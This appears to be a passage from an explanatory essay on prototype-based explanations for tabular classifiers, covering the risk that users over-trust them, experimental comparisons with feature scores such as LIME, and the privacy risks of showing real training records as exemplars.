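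One proposed remedy is to show parts of cases instead of whole ones. A part would be a small group of columns with a range for each, such as a floor area of at least 250 m², a distance of at most 2 km from the centre, and a construction date of 2020 or later. A reader could recognise this as a luxury property without looking at the other columns. However, no neural network can yet learn such parts for tables in general. A range of values is also not a training case, so someone who wants to know which cases determined a decision would still need the full rows.

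### Prototypes in tables and the risk of overreliance

Karolczak and Stefanowski, who use "prototype" for both whole exemplars and parts, argue that researchers have neglected prototypes for tabular data. They draw on prototype theory to argue that people can check a prototype quickly and easily, whereas reading scores for dozens of columns takes slow, deliberate thought. People who find this too hard may simply trust the result, but a prototype that clearly doesn't fit the input would make them stop and examine the decision.

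The lorikeet example supports this last step, but the dog breeds show that a mismatch can alert only people who can see it. A loan officer might notice that an applicant has twice the exemplar's debt, but not that an unusual combination of six ordinary values makes the comparison worthless.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite experiments in which feature scores made people worse at detecting errors or more willing to accept wrong predictions. These results are a good reason to distrust feature scores, but they don't show that prototypes are better, since HIVE found that people were similarly willing to accept wrong predictions from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Hase and Bansal compared feature scores and prototypes directly on census records. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a few weighted features, raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's output by 11.3 points.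 Prototype explanations raised it by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

Those participants had technical training, but Karolczak and Stefanowski are mainly concerned with people who have none. They acknowledge that the mental benefits they describe are still largely unproven in real, high-pressure work. They also propose using prototypes alongside feature scores, with the prototype as a quick first check. This is a reasonable design to test, but people who are usually reassured by the prototype could become less likely to check the feature scores.

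### The privacy cost

Exemplars show users other people's data. A blocked sender who sees three training messages is reading what three other people wrote, perhaps in private. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that using real patient or financial records as exemplars creates severe risks under data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR. One risk is membership inference, where an outsider works out that a particular person's record was in the training data. Another is linkage, where someone identifies the person by combining the record with other information. Removing the name may not prevent linkage if the record still includes an age, a district and a rare diagnosis.

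A small fixed set exposes fewer people than ordinary k-NN. If a filter with 50,000 training messages always uses the same 50 in its explanations, the other 49,950 stay private. A filter that shows the nearest neighbours from the full set reveals different messages for different inputs, so a user could collect many of them by submitting slightly altered text. With a fixed set, the same 50 people appear in every explanation, and the operator can ask them for permission. Unusual cases, which often best show where a classifier performs poorly, are also the easiest to trace to a person.

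Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest generating artificial prototypes that resemble the data, with a mathematically guaranteed limit on what they reveal about any individual. An operator could use these to illustrate a class, or as the reference set of a new classifier. Because the prototypes are artificial, a sender would still not see the real messages behind a decision. The operator could instead show the real messages only to an auditor bound to confidentiality, but the sender would then have to trust the auditor's account.
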